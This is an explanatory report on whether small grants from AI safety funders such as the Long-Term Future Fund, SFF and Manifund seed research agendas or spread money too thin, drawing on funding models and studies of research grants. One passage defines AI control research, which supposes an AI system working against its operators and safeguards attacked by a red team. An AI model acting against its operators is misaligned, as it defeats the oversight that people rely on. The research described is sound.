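# Small-grant and regranting funders in AI safety: do many small grants seed research agendas or spread money too thin?

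## Small-grant funders in AI safety and the question of scale

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Philanthropy pays for much of this work outside AI companies and governments. A few large foundations employ staff who look for promising organisations and commit millions of dollars at a time. Several smaller funders give between a few hundred and a few hundred thousand dollars, often to a single researcher or a group less than a year old. It is an open question whether these small grants start lines of research that later grow, or spread limited money over more projects than it can properly support.

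### The funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 and closed in August 2026. Anyone could apply, and a small group of fund managers chose the grants. EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, counts over 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 a grant. The payout report *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists $982,469 for 18 grantees. The money went mostly to early, speculative work, much of it by individuals. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened with about $1 million of seed money and expects to keep most of its grants below $150,000.

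The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, estimate how much good further money would do for each applicant, and software turns their estimates into grants. The totals in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* rise from $2.01 million in 2019 to $19.86 million in the main round of 2024. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million for 2025, of which about $9.7 million depends on recipients finding matching donations elsewhere. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. SFF is only loosely a small-grant funder. The 88 entries in its 2025 table range from $15,950 to $2,035,000, with a median of about $240,000, and the eight entries above $1 million make up a third of the total.

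Manifund runs a website where people publicly seek money for projects. Its regranting programme gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who each decide alone whom to fund. As of July 2026, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counted $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, made by 22 regrantors. The average grant, about $15,000, is the smallest of the four funders. In the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, 72 of 146 grants were for about $5,000 or less, including $502 for a researcher to travel from China to a conference. The largest grant of that cycle, $200,000, went to Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI.

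Lightcone Commons is the newcomer, opened in the summer of 2026 by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong. Donors can use the platform to follow the rankings of evaluators they trust and share the cost of projects that several of them like. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), its founder Oliver Habryka expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first round and hoped for similar sums every three months. By mid-November the first round's grants were settled, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*.

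Adding these totals would double-count money that passes through more than one funder. Tallinn funds SFF and is also one of the largest donors in the first round of Lightcone Commons. LTFF, which received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF in 2021, put about $2 million into that round before it closed. SFF's total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million organised by another programme, Lightspeed Grants. SFF's 2025 table lists $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which now runs the Commons.

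These sums are modest compared with those of the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which draws most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. That grant is more than four and a half times what LTFF gave away in total, and would have paid for some 3,800 grants of LTFF's average size. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, about ten times SFF's entire 2025 round.

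### Agendas, thresholds and S-shaped returns

Small funders usually hope to start a research agenda, which is a line of research with a shared question and method, usually pursued by several people or groups. AI control is an example. Its question is how to get useful work out of an AI system that might be working against its operators, and its method is to build safeguards and then have a red team attack them. Redwood Research, a laboratory in Berkeley, pioneered it, and other groups now work on it.

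The marginal return of a grant is the extra good that the next dollar does, given what the project already has. Funders commonly assume that this return falls as a project receives more money. Habryka uses this assumption to explain Lightcone Commons to donors, who are to fund the best project until more money there would do no more good than at the second-best, then fund both. If returns fall this way, spreading money across projects makes sense, because each project's first dollars do the most good.

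Some projects work differently. A hypothetical research group needs a lead researcher, two engineers and a computing budget before it can run a proper experiment. The figures below are invented, and the points represent whatever results the donor cares about.

| Yearly budget | Total results (points) | Added by the last $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2 | 2 |
| $200,000 | 6 | 4 |
| $300,000 | 20 | 14 |
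| $400,000 | 50 | 30 |
| $500,000 | 80 | 30 |
| $600,000 | 92 | 12 |
| $700,000 | 97 | 5 |

A graph of the totals forms a stretched S, nearly flat, then steep, then nearly flat again. With these S-shaped returns, early money achieves little, money near the threshold achieves much, and later money achieves less again. The threshold is the level of funding below which the group yields little, here around $300,000. Critical mass is a more demanding standard, the amount of people and money at which an organisation or agenda can sustain itself and produce results at a normal rate. It can then, for instance, replace a member who leaves and plan beyond its current grant. In the example, that might mean $500,000 a year.

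A $100,000 grant is worth 2 points to this group if it arrives alone and 30 if others have already given $300,000, so a funder learns very little from a grant's size without knowing where the recipient stands on the curve. In practice nobody knows the curve, though organisations sometimes describe their own. Balsa Research, which campaigns to reform American shipping law and has nothing to do with AI, does so unusually plainly. In *Giving Tuesday*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted its fundraising letter, in which Jennifer Chen, who ran Balsa almost alone until 2026, writes that about $100,000 a year is enough to keep it open. An exceptional $280,000 in 2025 let her hire a full-time analyst, and she reports that research output and outreach in Washington then rose significantly. She estimates that $250,000 would keep things roughly as they are and that Balsa could realistically use at most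 $650,000 in a year. These figures suggest an S-shaped curve, at least at the lower end, but Balsa was raising money and had every reason to show the steepest returns just above its present budget.

### The person, the organisation and the agenda

Much of the disagreement about small grants comes from discussing funding thresholds without specifying whether they apply to a person, an organisation or a research agenda. These thresholds can differ greatly.

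The threshold for funding one researcher is low, roughly the cost of living for long enough to produce something that others can judge. A reader in the discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* quotes LTFF's rule of thumb that new and unproven grantees would often get roughly 70% of what they could earn in industry. Someone who could earn $115,000 would then cost about $80,000 a year, and a $40,000 grant would buy six months of full-time work. Two weeks' pay is too little to achieve much, and EA Funds points out that people who cannot secure money in time may settle for a PhD or a safe job instead. The upper limit is also low, because one person can only use so much money.

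The same $40,000 is too little to offer employment contracts at an organisation that needs five staff. Balsa puts the full cost of an analyst at about $150,000 a year. At that rate five people cost $750,000, and $40,000 covers less than three weeks of payroll. If the five are already in post and paid, however, $40,000 may be very well spent on a part-time editor, which Balsa prices at about that amount, if the group has a backlog of unpublished drafts.

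An agenda can be in good health while every organisation within it is small, provided that the people involved build on one another's work. SFF's 2025 round has a possible case in agent foundations, the largely mathematical study of what it means for an idealised agent to have beliefs, goals and reasons for acting. On a loose reading (SFF does not sort its grants by agenda) at least seven entries belong there:

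- the Agent Foundations Field Network, with $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design;
- the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, with $140,000;
- the Eisenstat Research Program, with $593,000;
- research led by John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor, with $258,000, $230,000 and $202,000.

None of these budgets is large, but together they come to almost $1.7 million. Whether they amount to one agenda with a respectable budget or several separate efforts of one or two people depends on how far they share a method and use each other's results, which the table of grants doesn't show. An argument about dilution can easily switch between individual amounts and the total, since a critic who looks at the $79,000 and a defender who looks at the $1.7 million are both reading the numbers correctly.

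### Two views of many small grants

In the post that launched the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds argues for small first grants. It cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropic spending. If anything close to that arrives, EA Funds argues, organisations able to use the money will be scarce. Organisations take time to build and mostly begin with small sums. A first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all, yet many institutional funders do not make grants of that size. EA Funds also argues that reliable early money makes more people willing to start something, since doing so otherwise means months of uncertain fundraising. It adds that open applications turn up projects no funder would have thought to ask for.

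On this view, the follow-on funder, a larger one that supports a project after others have funded its start, depends on the small funder for projects. EA Funds expects most of its grants to yield little or nothing and a rare large success to make up for the rest. That is a reasonable way to run a portfolio, but it makes the claim hard to test, because the claim predicts that many projects will fail. EA Funds was also raising money when it wrote this, and although it says that many good organisations got their first funding from LTFF, it does not say how many of the 820 grants led to such an organisation.

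The opposing view is that small grants can fall on the flat part of the curve, where extra money adds little. If a group needs $400,000 to do its work, then $60,000 mostly keeps it in existence, and a funder who makes ten such grants may end up with ten groups that still can't quite do their work. Raising small sums also takes time. Lightcone Commons puts the average wait for a charitable grant decision at more than six months and describes applicants having to approach dozens of funders one by one. A researcher on a six-month grant may therefore have to start looking for the next one almost immediately. Some cases on Manifund's list could be read this way. Apart Research, which trains people from many countries to do AI safety research, appealed for help in 2025 because its funding was about to end, and four regrantors gave it a total of $115,000. TransformerLens, a software library for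 studying the inner workings of language models, got about $18,000 of bridge funding in three pieces.

A bridge grant is wasteful only if no further funding follows, though, and it looks shrewd if a larger funder steps in a few months later. Balsa's grants were more clearly disappointing. It gave around $60,000 in all to two teams of academics, and Chen writes that neither has produced meaningful results so far. She attributes this to economists at prestigious institutions having so many other options that one more source of funding hardly influences them. The grants' limited effect on what the academics would have done anyway was at least as much of a problem as their size.

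Coefficient Giving's recent practice suggests a further objection, that a first grant need not be small. Where it has high conviction, it wants to "bet big from the start". It gave the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman an initial $10 million for an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. But Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, and a funder can skip the pilot when the founder's record already provides the evidence a pilot would. His case is little guide to funding unknown applicants with odd ideas, the people LTFF was set up to find.

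If small grants seed larger work, some of the people and groups that LTFF and Manifund funded first should have budgets many times larger a few years later, mostly from other funders. If small grants mainly sustain projects below their threshold, the same recipients should keep returning to the same small funders for about the same amounts. Wentworth fits neither pattern neatly. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* lists $50,000 for his alignment research, and by 2025 he had five times as much, still from a small-grant funder and under his own name.

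## When many small grants beat a few large ones

Small grants start agendas under some conditions and waste money under others, and an example with invented numbers helps show which. Suppose a field has 20 possible agendas, 2 of them are good, and nobody can tell which. An agenda yields nothing until it has received $1 million, an extreme case of S-shaped returns. Donors have $2 million. They could pick two agendas at random and give each $1 million. Or they could spend the first $1 million on seed grants of $50,000 to all 20 agendas, and a follow-on funder could put the second $1 million into one that looks promising after its seed grant.

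### The expected number of good agendas

A funder that picks two agendas at random, each with a 2 in 20 chance of being good, funds 0.2 good agendas on average. About four times in five, both are bad.

The result of seeding depends on how much a seed grant reveals. Suppose a good agenda looks promising after its seed grant 60% of the time, and a bad one 10% of the time. Both good agendas then look promising with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, exactly one does with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and neither does with probability 0.16. Among the 18 bad agendas, 1.8 look promising on average. The follow-on funder can't tell these from the good ones, so it picks at random from all the agendas that look promising.

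| Bad agendas that look promising | How often this happens | Chance of picking a good agenda if one looks promising | Chance of picking a good agenda if both look promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 4 or more | 10% | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Weighted average | | 0.455 | 0.590 |

The chance that the second million goes to a good agenda is therefore 0.48 × 0.455 + 0.36 × 0.590 = 0.43. (About 2% of the time nothing looks promising, and picking at random then adds almost nothing.) Making seed grants first funds more than twice as many good agendas as picking at random, even though half the money goes to grants that yield no results of their own.

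The advantage disappears if good and bad agendas look promising equally often after a seed grant. The follow-on funder then picks at random, and the second million funds an average of 0.1 good agendas, half of what two random picks achieve. If there is no follow-on funder, the donors have 20 agendas with $50,000 each, all far below the threshold, so the number of good agendas adequately funded is 0.

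### Where the answer flips

The table below varies only the share of bad agendas that look promising after a seed grant. The share for good agendas stays at 60%.

| Share of bad agendas that look promising | Good agendas funded by seeding |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.27 |
| 28% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.10 |

The answer flips at about 28%. Beyond that point the donors would do better to pick two agendas blindly.

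The line falls there because seeding uses up half the money, so as a rule of thumb the one remaining large grant has to be at least twice as good a bet as a random one. Seeding must raise the chance that the chosen agenda is good from 10% to 20%, which means raising the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. So a promising result from a seed grant has to be a little more than twice as likely for a good agenda as for a bad one. That is a modest standard, but seed grants may not meet it. At the salary of about $80,000 used earlier for a new grantee, $50,000 buys seven or eight months of one person's work, and someone then has to judge from that work whether the agenda deserves twenty times as much.

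The chance of a follow-on matters as much as the quality of the evidence. If follow-on funding comes only some of the time, and the second million otherwise achieves nothing, the 0.43 falls in proportion. Below a chance of about 46%, seeding does worse than the 0.2 from picking at random. A small funder that counts only its own million, which would fund 0.1 good agendas at random, may find seeding worthwhile even when the chance of a follow-on is only 23%. But that ignores what the second million could have funded elsewhere.

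The search also has to be cheap. With seed grants of $165,000, the plan would cost $4.3 million in all, and the same amount placed at random would also fund about 0.43 good agendas. Applicants spend time on top of that. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). At that rate, the twenty winning proposals alone would take one person more than a year of full-time work. A $50,000 grant clearly needs a much shorter form.

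Seeding is more worthwhile when there is more follow-on money, because the seed grants cost the same however many agendas get funded afterwards. With $3 million, the donors could seed all 20 agendas and then fund two of those that look promising. That would yield 0.80 good agendas on average, compared with 0.30 from funding three at random.

### What the model leaves out

The worst result, zero without a follow-on funder, depends entirely on the assumption that an agenda yields nothing below $1 million. Suppose instead that results grow in proportion to money. The 20 seed grants then give each of the two good agendas a twentieth of a full budget, worth 0.1 of a good agenda in total. A $1 million grant to an agenda picked at random would yield the same on average. Seeding therefore does no worse than the single grant even if nobody follows on, and a follow-on grant adds 0.43. If each extra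 dollar yields less than the one before, the seed grants do better than the single grant. They may also have value beyond an agenda's results, such as a trained researcher or a negative finding that stops other people from wasting a year.

Seeding looks better if we assume that nobody can tell the agendas apart in advance. A donor whose hunches are right 22% of the time, instead of 10%, would fund about 0.43 good agendas on average with two large grants and no search. The same donor could also use those hunches to seed fewer, better candidates, though.

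There is also some tension between the threshold and the idea that seed grants are informative, since it is odd for $50,000 to achieve nothing and still show which agendas are good. The two fit together well enough for mathematical work, because one person can find out in half a year whether an idea leads anywhere. When a line of research needs a whole team from the start, a small grant mostly tests whether the applicant is capable and reliable. That is useful to a follow-on funder, but it is weaker evidence about the agenda.

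### A seed-and-follow-on scheme in practice

Since 1982, the US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) has given small firms a first award to try out an idea, and winners can apply for a larger one about nine months later. The legal limits are now $305,000 for the first stage and $2 million for the second, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2026). The limits were lower when the economist Sabrina Howell studied the programme at the Department of Energy, where awards were usually about $150,000 and $1 million.

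Officials rank the applicants in each competition and fund those above a cut-off. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) compares firms just above and just below the cut-off, which should be much alike apart from the money. In an earlier draft, Howell estimated that a first award increased a firm's chance of later raising venture capital from 10% to 19%, with more than two-thirds of the effect appearing within two years. At $150,000 an award, that is one additional venture-backed firm for roughly every $1.7 million. Patents and revenue also rose, and the gains were larger for firms that were short of money.

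Howell also examined why the award helps. In a passage quoted by ITIF (2017), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, she writes that the money "funds proof-of-concept work that reduces investor uncertainty about the technology." She thinks the award probably doesn't help by showing investors that experts approve of the firm. The proof-of-concept explanation is close to how a seed grant has to work in the model, although a grant that improves a firm and a grant that reveals its quality would look the same in these data.

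In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, Howell reports that the $1 million second-stage awards had no measurable effect apart from a small one on patents. Almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and a disproportionate share of those firms had raised venture capital. The rules seem to have kept them out, because a firm could not change its business strategy or be more than half owned by investors. A follow-on funder in that position chooses among the projects other funders have left. The first-stage grants still worked because private investors provided the follow-on funding.

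Venture capitalists look for profit, so their interest in a firm is only a rough sign that its technology is good. The scheme also had less effect on larger firms that won many awards, where the grants seem to have replaced private money. Both points suggest that seed grants help newcomers with few other sources of money the most.

Howell and colleagues also compared two kinds of SBIR competition that the US Air Force ran side by side. In one, firms applied to solve a tightly specified problem, such as replacing silver paint on aircraft. In the other, they could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition raised the chances of military adoption and later venture investment, while winning a tightly specified one had no measurable effect. This gives some support, at least in defence technology, to EA Funds' claim that open applications turn up projects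 no funder would have asked for.

NSF has made seed grants of nearly the same size as those in the model. Its Small Grants for Exploratory Research programme ran from 1990 to 2006, and SRI International, a non-profit research company, evaluated it for NSF. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) describes that evaluation. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns for more such grants, reports that the programme made nearly 5,000 grants averaging about $54,000, with transformative results tied to more than 10% of the projects. That share would be more informative alongside the same figure for NSF's ordinary grants, and it doesn't show how many of these researchers would have got the same results with money from elsewhere.

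### Grant size and results in established sciences

There is more research on the simpler question of whether the same money produces more science in many small grants or in a few large ones. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers, 19 of which examined how grant size relates to scientific performance, mostly measured by publications and citations. In 17 of the 19, larger grants brought no gain, a loss, or gains that levelled off above a certain size. In the other two, more money was associated with more results, but the researchers did not check whether the gains levelled off.

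The funding level at which returns start to diminish varies widely between fields. In one set of almost 3,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), laboratories with more than about $250,000–300,000 gained only modestly from further money, and output fell beyond $750,000. In a set of mental-health research grants, returns began to diminish only above $4.5 million. Adding people also brings diminishing returns, according to a study of nearly 400 heads of UK biology groups by Adam Eyre-Walker of the University of Sussex and colleagues, reported in Times Higher Education. Larger groups published more papers, but the gains shrank as groups grew.

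These findings show that extra money eventually stops helping, but they offer much less evidence about whether the first money helps. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, though they suspect that critical mass "may not necessarily be very high." Several of the studies they reviewed favour teams of about five to eight people. At the $150,000 a year Balsa pays per analyst, such a team, though small by university standards, would cost $750,000 to $1.2 million a year, or about 18 to 29 times the average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

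Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared funding with impact for 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology who won grants from the country's natural-science council in 2002. They measured impact by each researcher's papers, citations, citations to the most cited paper, and very highly cited papers over the following years. They then fitted the equation I = aF^b, where I is impact, F is funding, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. If b is below 1, doubling the money less than doubles the impact. For citations in ecology, b was 0.73, so two half-sized grants would bring about 21% more citations than one full-sized grant (2^0.27 ≈ 1.21).

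Fortin and Currie's twelve estimates of b run from 0.22 to 1.14. Seven are significantly below 1, and the data can't distinguish the other five from 1, including all three for citations. Small grants therefore did better on some measures and about equally well on others. Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher on twice the average funding with two researchers on the average. The single researcher's best paper drew 14% fewer citations on average than the pair's best paper, and the pair produced 20% more highly cited papers. They argue that results vary so much between people that funding two researchers works better than giving one researcher twice as much. The same reasoning favours seed grants in the model.

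Some of Fortin and Currie's data may count against very small grants. In animal biology and chemistry, the number of papers seems to stay flat until a researcher has about $16,000–25,000 a year, then rises roughly in proportion to funding (b is 0.98 and 1.12). That resembles the lower half of an S-shaped curve. Fortin and Currie warn that they have too few data to establish the bend, but if it is real, splitting grants below that level would have been wasteful.

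Kieron Flanagan, a lecturer in science policy, called the findings "plausible" but the paper's definition of impact "narrow" in Times Higher Education's *Concentrate cash, dilute impact, scientists warn*. Starting a research agenda is quite different from collecting citations, and one large study tries to measure agenda-starting more directly.

### Do small grants start new topics?

In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics in life science and medicine*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) studied 182,810 Japanese research grants that began between 1991 and 2013. Librarians label medical papers with standard keywords, and the researchers called a keyword emerging in a given year if it was among the 5% growing fastest in use. They counted how many emerging keywords each grant-holder's papers contained in the six years after the grant began. They also counted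 a stricter group of keywords that appeared at least ten times as often a decade later. Apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death, qualified in 1991, and work on it won a Nobel Prize in 2002.

Researchers with larger grants produced more emerging keywords each, but fewer per yen. The number of keywords rose in proportion to funding for grants of up to 5 million yen and more slowly beyond that. Five million yen is about $45,000 at 110 yen to the dollar, so the most efficient grants were about as large as the seed grants in the model. The best-performing types included grants for exploratory work and for early-career researchers. Ohniwa and colleagues conclude that Japan should spread its money widely, including to people without outstanding records.

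The study's design favours that conclusion, though. It measures efficiency by dividing all the keywords in a researcher's later papers by the size of the grant, whether or not the grant paid for those papers. A professor who wins a few thousand dollars therefore scores as highly efficient even if they would have written several fashionable papers anyway. Counting only the increase after the grant would be fairer and might change the ranking. The study also excludes papers by other investigators on the same grant, which penalises large grants because they usually support more people. And a keyword can spread because many people follow a fashion, so using it early is weaker evidence of starting a trend than it seems.

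In an earlier paper, *Researcher dynamics in the generation of Emerging Topics in life sciences and medicine* (2022), the same group found that the topics that later led to Nobel Prizes tended to come from smaller teams with little previous work on them. A later study, summarised by the University of Tsukuba, linked the growing standardisation of research topics to a lower yield of prize-level topics. Both findings suggest that funding a variety of outsiders has value, but neither study compares grants of different sizes.

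### Why the question remains open

No experiment has settled the matter. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that these studies do not randomly assign grants of different sizes, so they can't establish that grant size caused the results. They nevertheless regard diminishing returns as the common pattern, and they add that spreading money allows more exploration of untried ideas. In favor of larger grants, they cite the argument that small groups often lack the critical mass for ideas to build on one another, and they note that some science needs shared equipment, such as telescopes or supercomputers, that no small grant could buy. Bloch, Kladakis and Sørensen (2023), in *Size matters! On the implications of increasing the size of research grants*, also list economies of scale and giving more to the most productive researchers among the arguments for larger grants.

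Publications and citations are also poor measures of progress. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* makes this point about medical research, where the goal is progress against disease. Bajgar and Karapetyan (2025), in *Research Grants and Independent Scientific Contributions*, warn that the usual measures may understate what grants achieve because they ignore whether the grant-holder led the work or only contributed to it. This matters for small first grants, whose main purpose is often to let someone lead a project for the first time.

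Gigerenzer and colleagues describe studies of some 130,000 NIH grants that compared reviewers' scores with later results. Reviewers could pick out the top 2% of applications, but their scores barely predicted results between there and the top 20%, where most funding decisions are made. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, reviewers managed 0.54 among the top fifth. This supports the model's premise that nobody can tell good agendas from bad ones in advance.

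This also weakens the case for seed grants, because somebody has to judge their results too. The model's seed grants, with rates of 60% and 10%, would score 0.75 on the same scale, and the break-even case with 28% would score 0.66. NIH applicants usually include preliminary results, so its reviewers were already judging something like what a seed grant produces. The comparison is rough, since ranking a group of strong applications is harder than separating good agendas from bad ones. But a follow-on funder who expects a seed grant to settle whether an agenda is good may be too optimistic.

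### How far this carries over to a young field

The grants in the Canadian and Japanese studies mostly supplemented an existing job. The Japanese grants did not pay the lead researcher's salary, and the Canadian ones covered supplies, students and field work. Small grants look efficient in these studies partly because a university had already covered the basic costs of doing research, including the researcher's salary, an office and often a laboratory.

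An independent AI safety researcher often has no employer paying their salary. If the bend in the Canadian data is real, a comparable minimum grant in AI safety would have to cover $80,000 for salary and $16,000–25,000 for everything else, or around $100,000 a year. At that rate, $40,000 would last less than five months. This estimate is very rough because it applies costs from Canadian laboratories of twenty years ago to people who mainly need a computer. Even so, the most efficient grant size in Japan may be too small for someone without a university post.

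The finding that two modest attempts often beat one expensive one, because attempts vary so much, should carry over better. It depends on how unpredictable research is, and a young field has fewer track records to go by. Funders in a small field may also know most applicants personally, which could improve their judgement but could equally lead them all to make the same mistakes.

The biggest difference between biology and AI safety is follow-on money. When a new topic appears in biology, thousands of laboratories can take it up with their own budgets, so an agenda can grow without any single funder choosing it. The Japanese group's work on researcher dynamics suggests that this has become rarer even in biology. In the 1990s many other researchers joined in developing a new topic, while today the people who reported it tend to carry on by themselves. In AI safety, follow-on money for a promising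 seed grant depends on a handful of funders. The zero in the model is therefore a realistic outcome for a young researcher whose grant runs out, whereas a professor in Japan would still have a salary and a laboratory.

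## Open applications: the Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

Until August 2026, an AI safety researcher with no employer, no track record and no introduction could still apply to the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's 2023 advertisement for a new chair described its application form as the largest that was always open. Most of what outsiders know about how the fund worked comes from its managers, who were unusually frank about what went wrong.

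### From form to decision

Before 2021 the fund took applications in three rounds a year. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the rounds with a form that anyone could submit at any time. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), written as she stepped down, she calls this the biggest change she pushed for. She guesses that it helped the fund a good deal because it brought in projects that other funders had no way of receiving.

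The chair passed each application to one fund manager, who read it, often interviewed the applicant, and might contact referees or outside experts before writing a short assessment. The payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, describes a $17,000 grant for research on the security of new biotechnology. Linchuan Zhang, the manager in charge, asked an academic in the field for frank comments, then checked the academic's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. He still felt he had relied on advisers more than he would have liked.

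Other managers could then add their views. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a sister fund, describes a formal version of this in *Our grantmaking process*. A principal investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, and other managers may read the assessment and add their own scores. Negative scores make sense because a grant can do harm, for instance by speeding up AI progress. At LTFF the group stage had mostly disappeared by 2023. Each manager had so many applications that one person usually did the whole evaluation, and the chair then reviewed it.

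Contested cases still went to a vote. In one, the fund approved a grant of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that runs about 15 projects for people new to AI safety, including a map of the field and a large question-and-answer site. The main evaluator strongly supported the grant, but two managers who examined it closely doubted that it met the fund's standard, and some worried that the group was spreading its effort too thinly.

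Zhang and colleagues explain that the managers leaned towards funding a project when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral, reasoning that a project somebody loves is more likely to become a large success than one that everybody mildly likes. The rule suits a fund that expects a few successes to make up for many failures. It also spreads money widely, since the fund can support projects that excite a single manager without the managers agreeing on which agendas matter most.

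Bergal stopped requiring all grantees to accept a public report, and from January 2022 to April 2023 unreported grants made up 11% of the money. Over the next eleven months, 13 grantees, who received about $530,000 in total, asked for no public report, and another 25, who received about $790,000, asked for anonymity. Bergal also stopped requiring detailed payout reports from managers, who were struggling to keep up with applications. She hoped they would write the reports anyway, but concedes that this was never likely without encouragement.

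She considered this a good trade, because the time went into making more grants. A commenter called Larks replied that LTFF was a poor candidate for secrecy, because it raised money from the public and anonymous grants withheld information from its donors. Zhang later became warier of anonymous grants too. He suspects that some grantees wanted anonymity only because having a publicly known funder can be a nuisance. The gaps make the fund's record harder to assess, especially as it also showed grantees its write-ups before publishing them.

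### Why the managers kept other jobs

At the end of 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) described its managers as volunteers. The fund later offered to pay them, but for most the work remained a side job of 3 to 10 hours a week. The fund asked for at least five hours, but Bergal says people often worked fewer. In 2023, EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh, who later led LTFF.

This was partly deliberate. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Parikh explains that the fund wanted the judgement of people who spend most of their time running organisations or doing research, the work it hoped to fund. He argues that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with that work, and that few people without years of experience in a field can form the conviction to back an unfashionable idea.

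The fund also struggled to find anyone willing to do more. Three permanent managers joined during Bergal's time there and then left, mostly to concentrate on their main work. Bergal doubted that people doing good research should also take on grantmaking, which she admits made her a weak recruiter. She also had a job at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2023), Zhang traced some of the fund's past problems to Bergal's uncertainty about whether her hours there were worth more than those at her day job. This puzzled him because he thought that, given the relative size of the two funders, a fifth hour a week at LTFF ought to matter more than a fortieth hour at Open Philanthropy.

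### Growth, acceptance rates and delays

Bergal gives totals for two periods, from which the shares and averages below follow.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share funded | 16% | 30% |
| Total | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

Total funding grew sevenfold while the average grant shrank slightly, so all the growth came from making more grants. The fund's other totals differ slightly from these. For 2022, its managers reported about 250 grants and $10 million in one place and over 250 projects and $12 million in another, which would make the average $40,000 to $48,000.

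The staff did not grow to match. Oliver Habryka, then one of the managers, estimated in 2023 that LTFF made its 250 or so grants a year with the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff. If full-time means 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, that is 3,000 hours a year, or less than three and a half hours for each of 878 applications, and those hours also covered the chair's administrative work. Habryka guessed that the Open Philanthropy team that funded community building made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff. If he was right, LTFF made about three times as many grants per person, though Zhang thought Open Philanthropy's grants were 10 to 20 times larger.

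Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of LTFF's applicants heard back within 29 days. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited a very long time. Bergal thinks rolling applications are a poor fit for part-time managers. With three rounds a year, managers could plan around short busy periods, but rolling applications required steady hours alongside their other commitments. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded similar work, collapsed in late 2022, which brought more applications and made each decision harder.

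Much of the delay came from the fund's reliance on Bergal, who assigned applications, tracked deadlines and gave the second opinion. New managers needed more of her time than experienced ones. She describes a shift from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". The fund eventually warned on its application form that it might miss applicants' deadlines and that they should apply elsewhere too. The delays were a serious weakness because applicants might be weeks from taking another job.

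ACX Grants, which the writer Scott Alexander runs through his blog, Astral Codex Ten, is more selective. It makes grants in separate rounds and for any cause. The blog's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants (6.4%), at least 27 of them for $50,000 or less. Grants went to zinc-rich corn, kidney donation, air purifiers for schools and a few AI projects, including $15,000 to train language models to report accurately on how they reach decisions.

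At that acceptance rate, LTFF would have funded 56 of its 878 applicants, and its $9.1 million would have averaged about $160,000 per grant. Few of the individuals who applied could have used that much, so LTFF's higher acceptance rate is partly to be expected of a fund for individuals. The applicant pools also differ, since ACX invites all kinds of ideas from a large general readership. Alexander writes that he turned down some good ideas because of conflicts of interest or lack of money, and others because nobody could examine them closely enough to feel comfortable funding them. So a shortage of evaluators' time also limited ACX, where it led to rejections.

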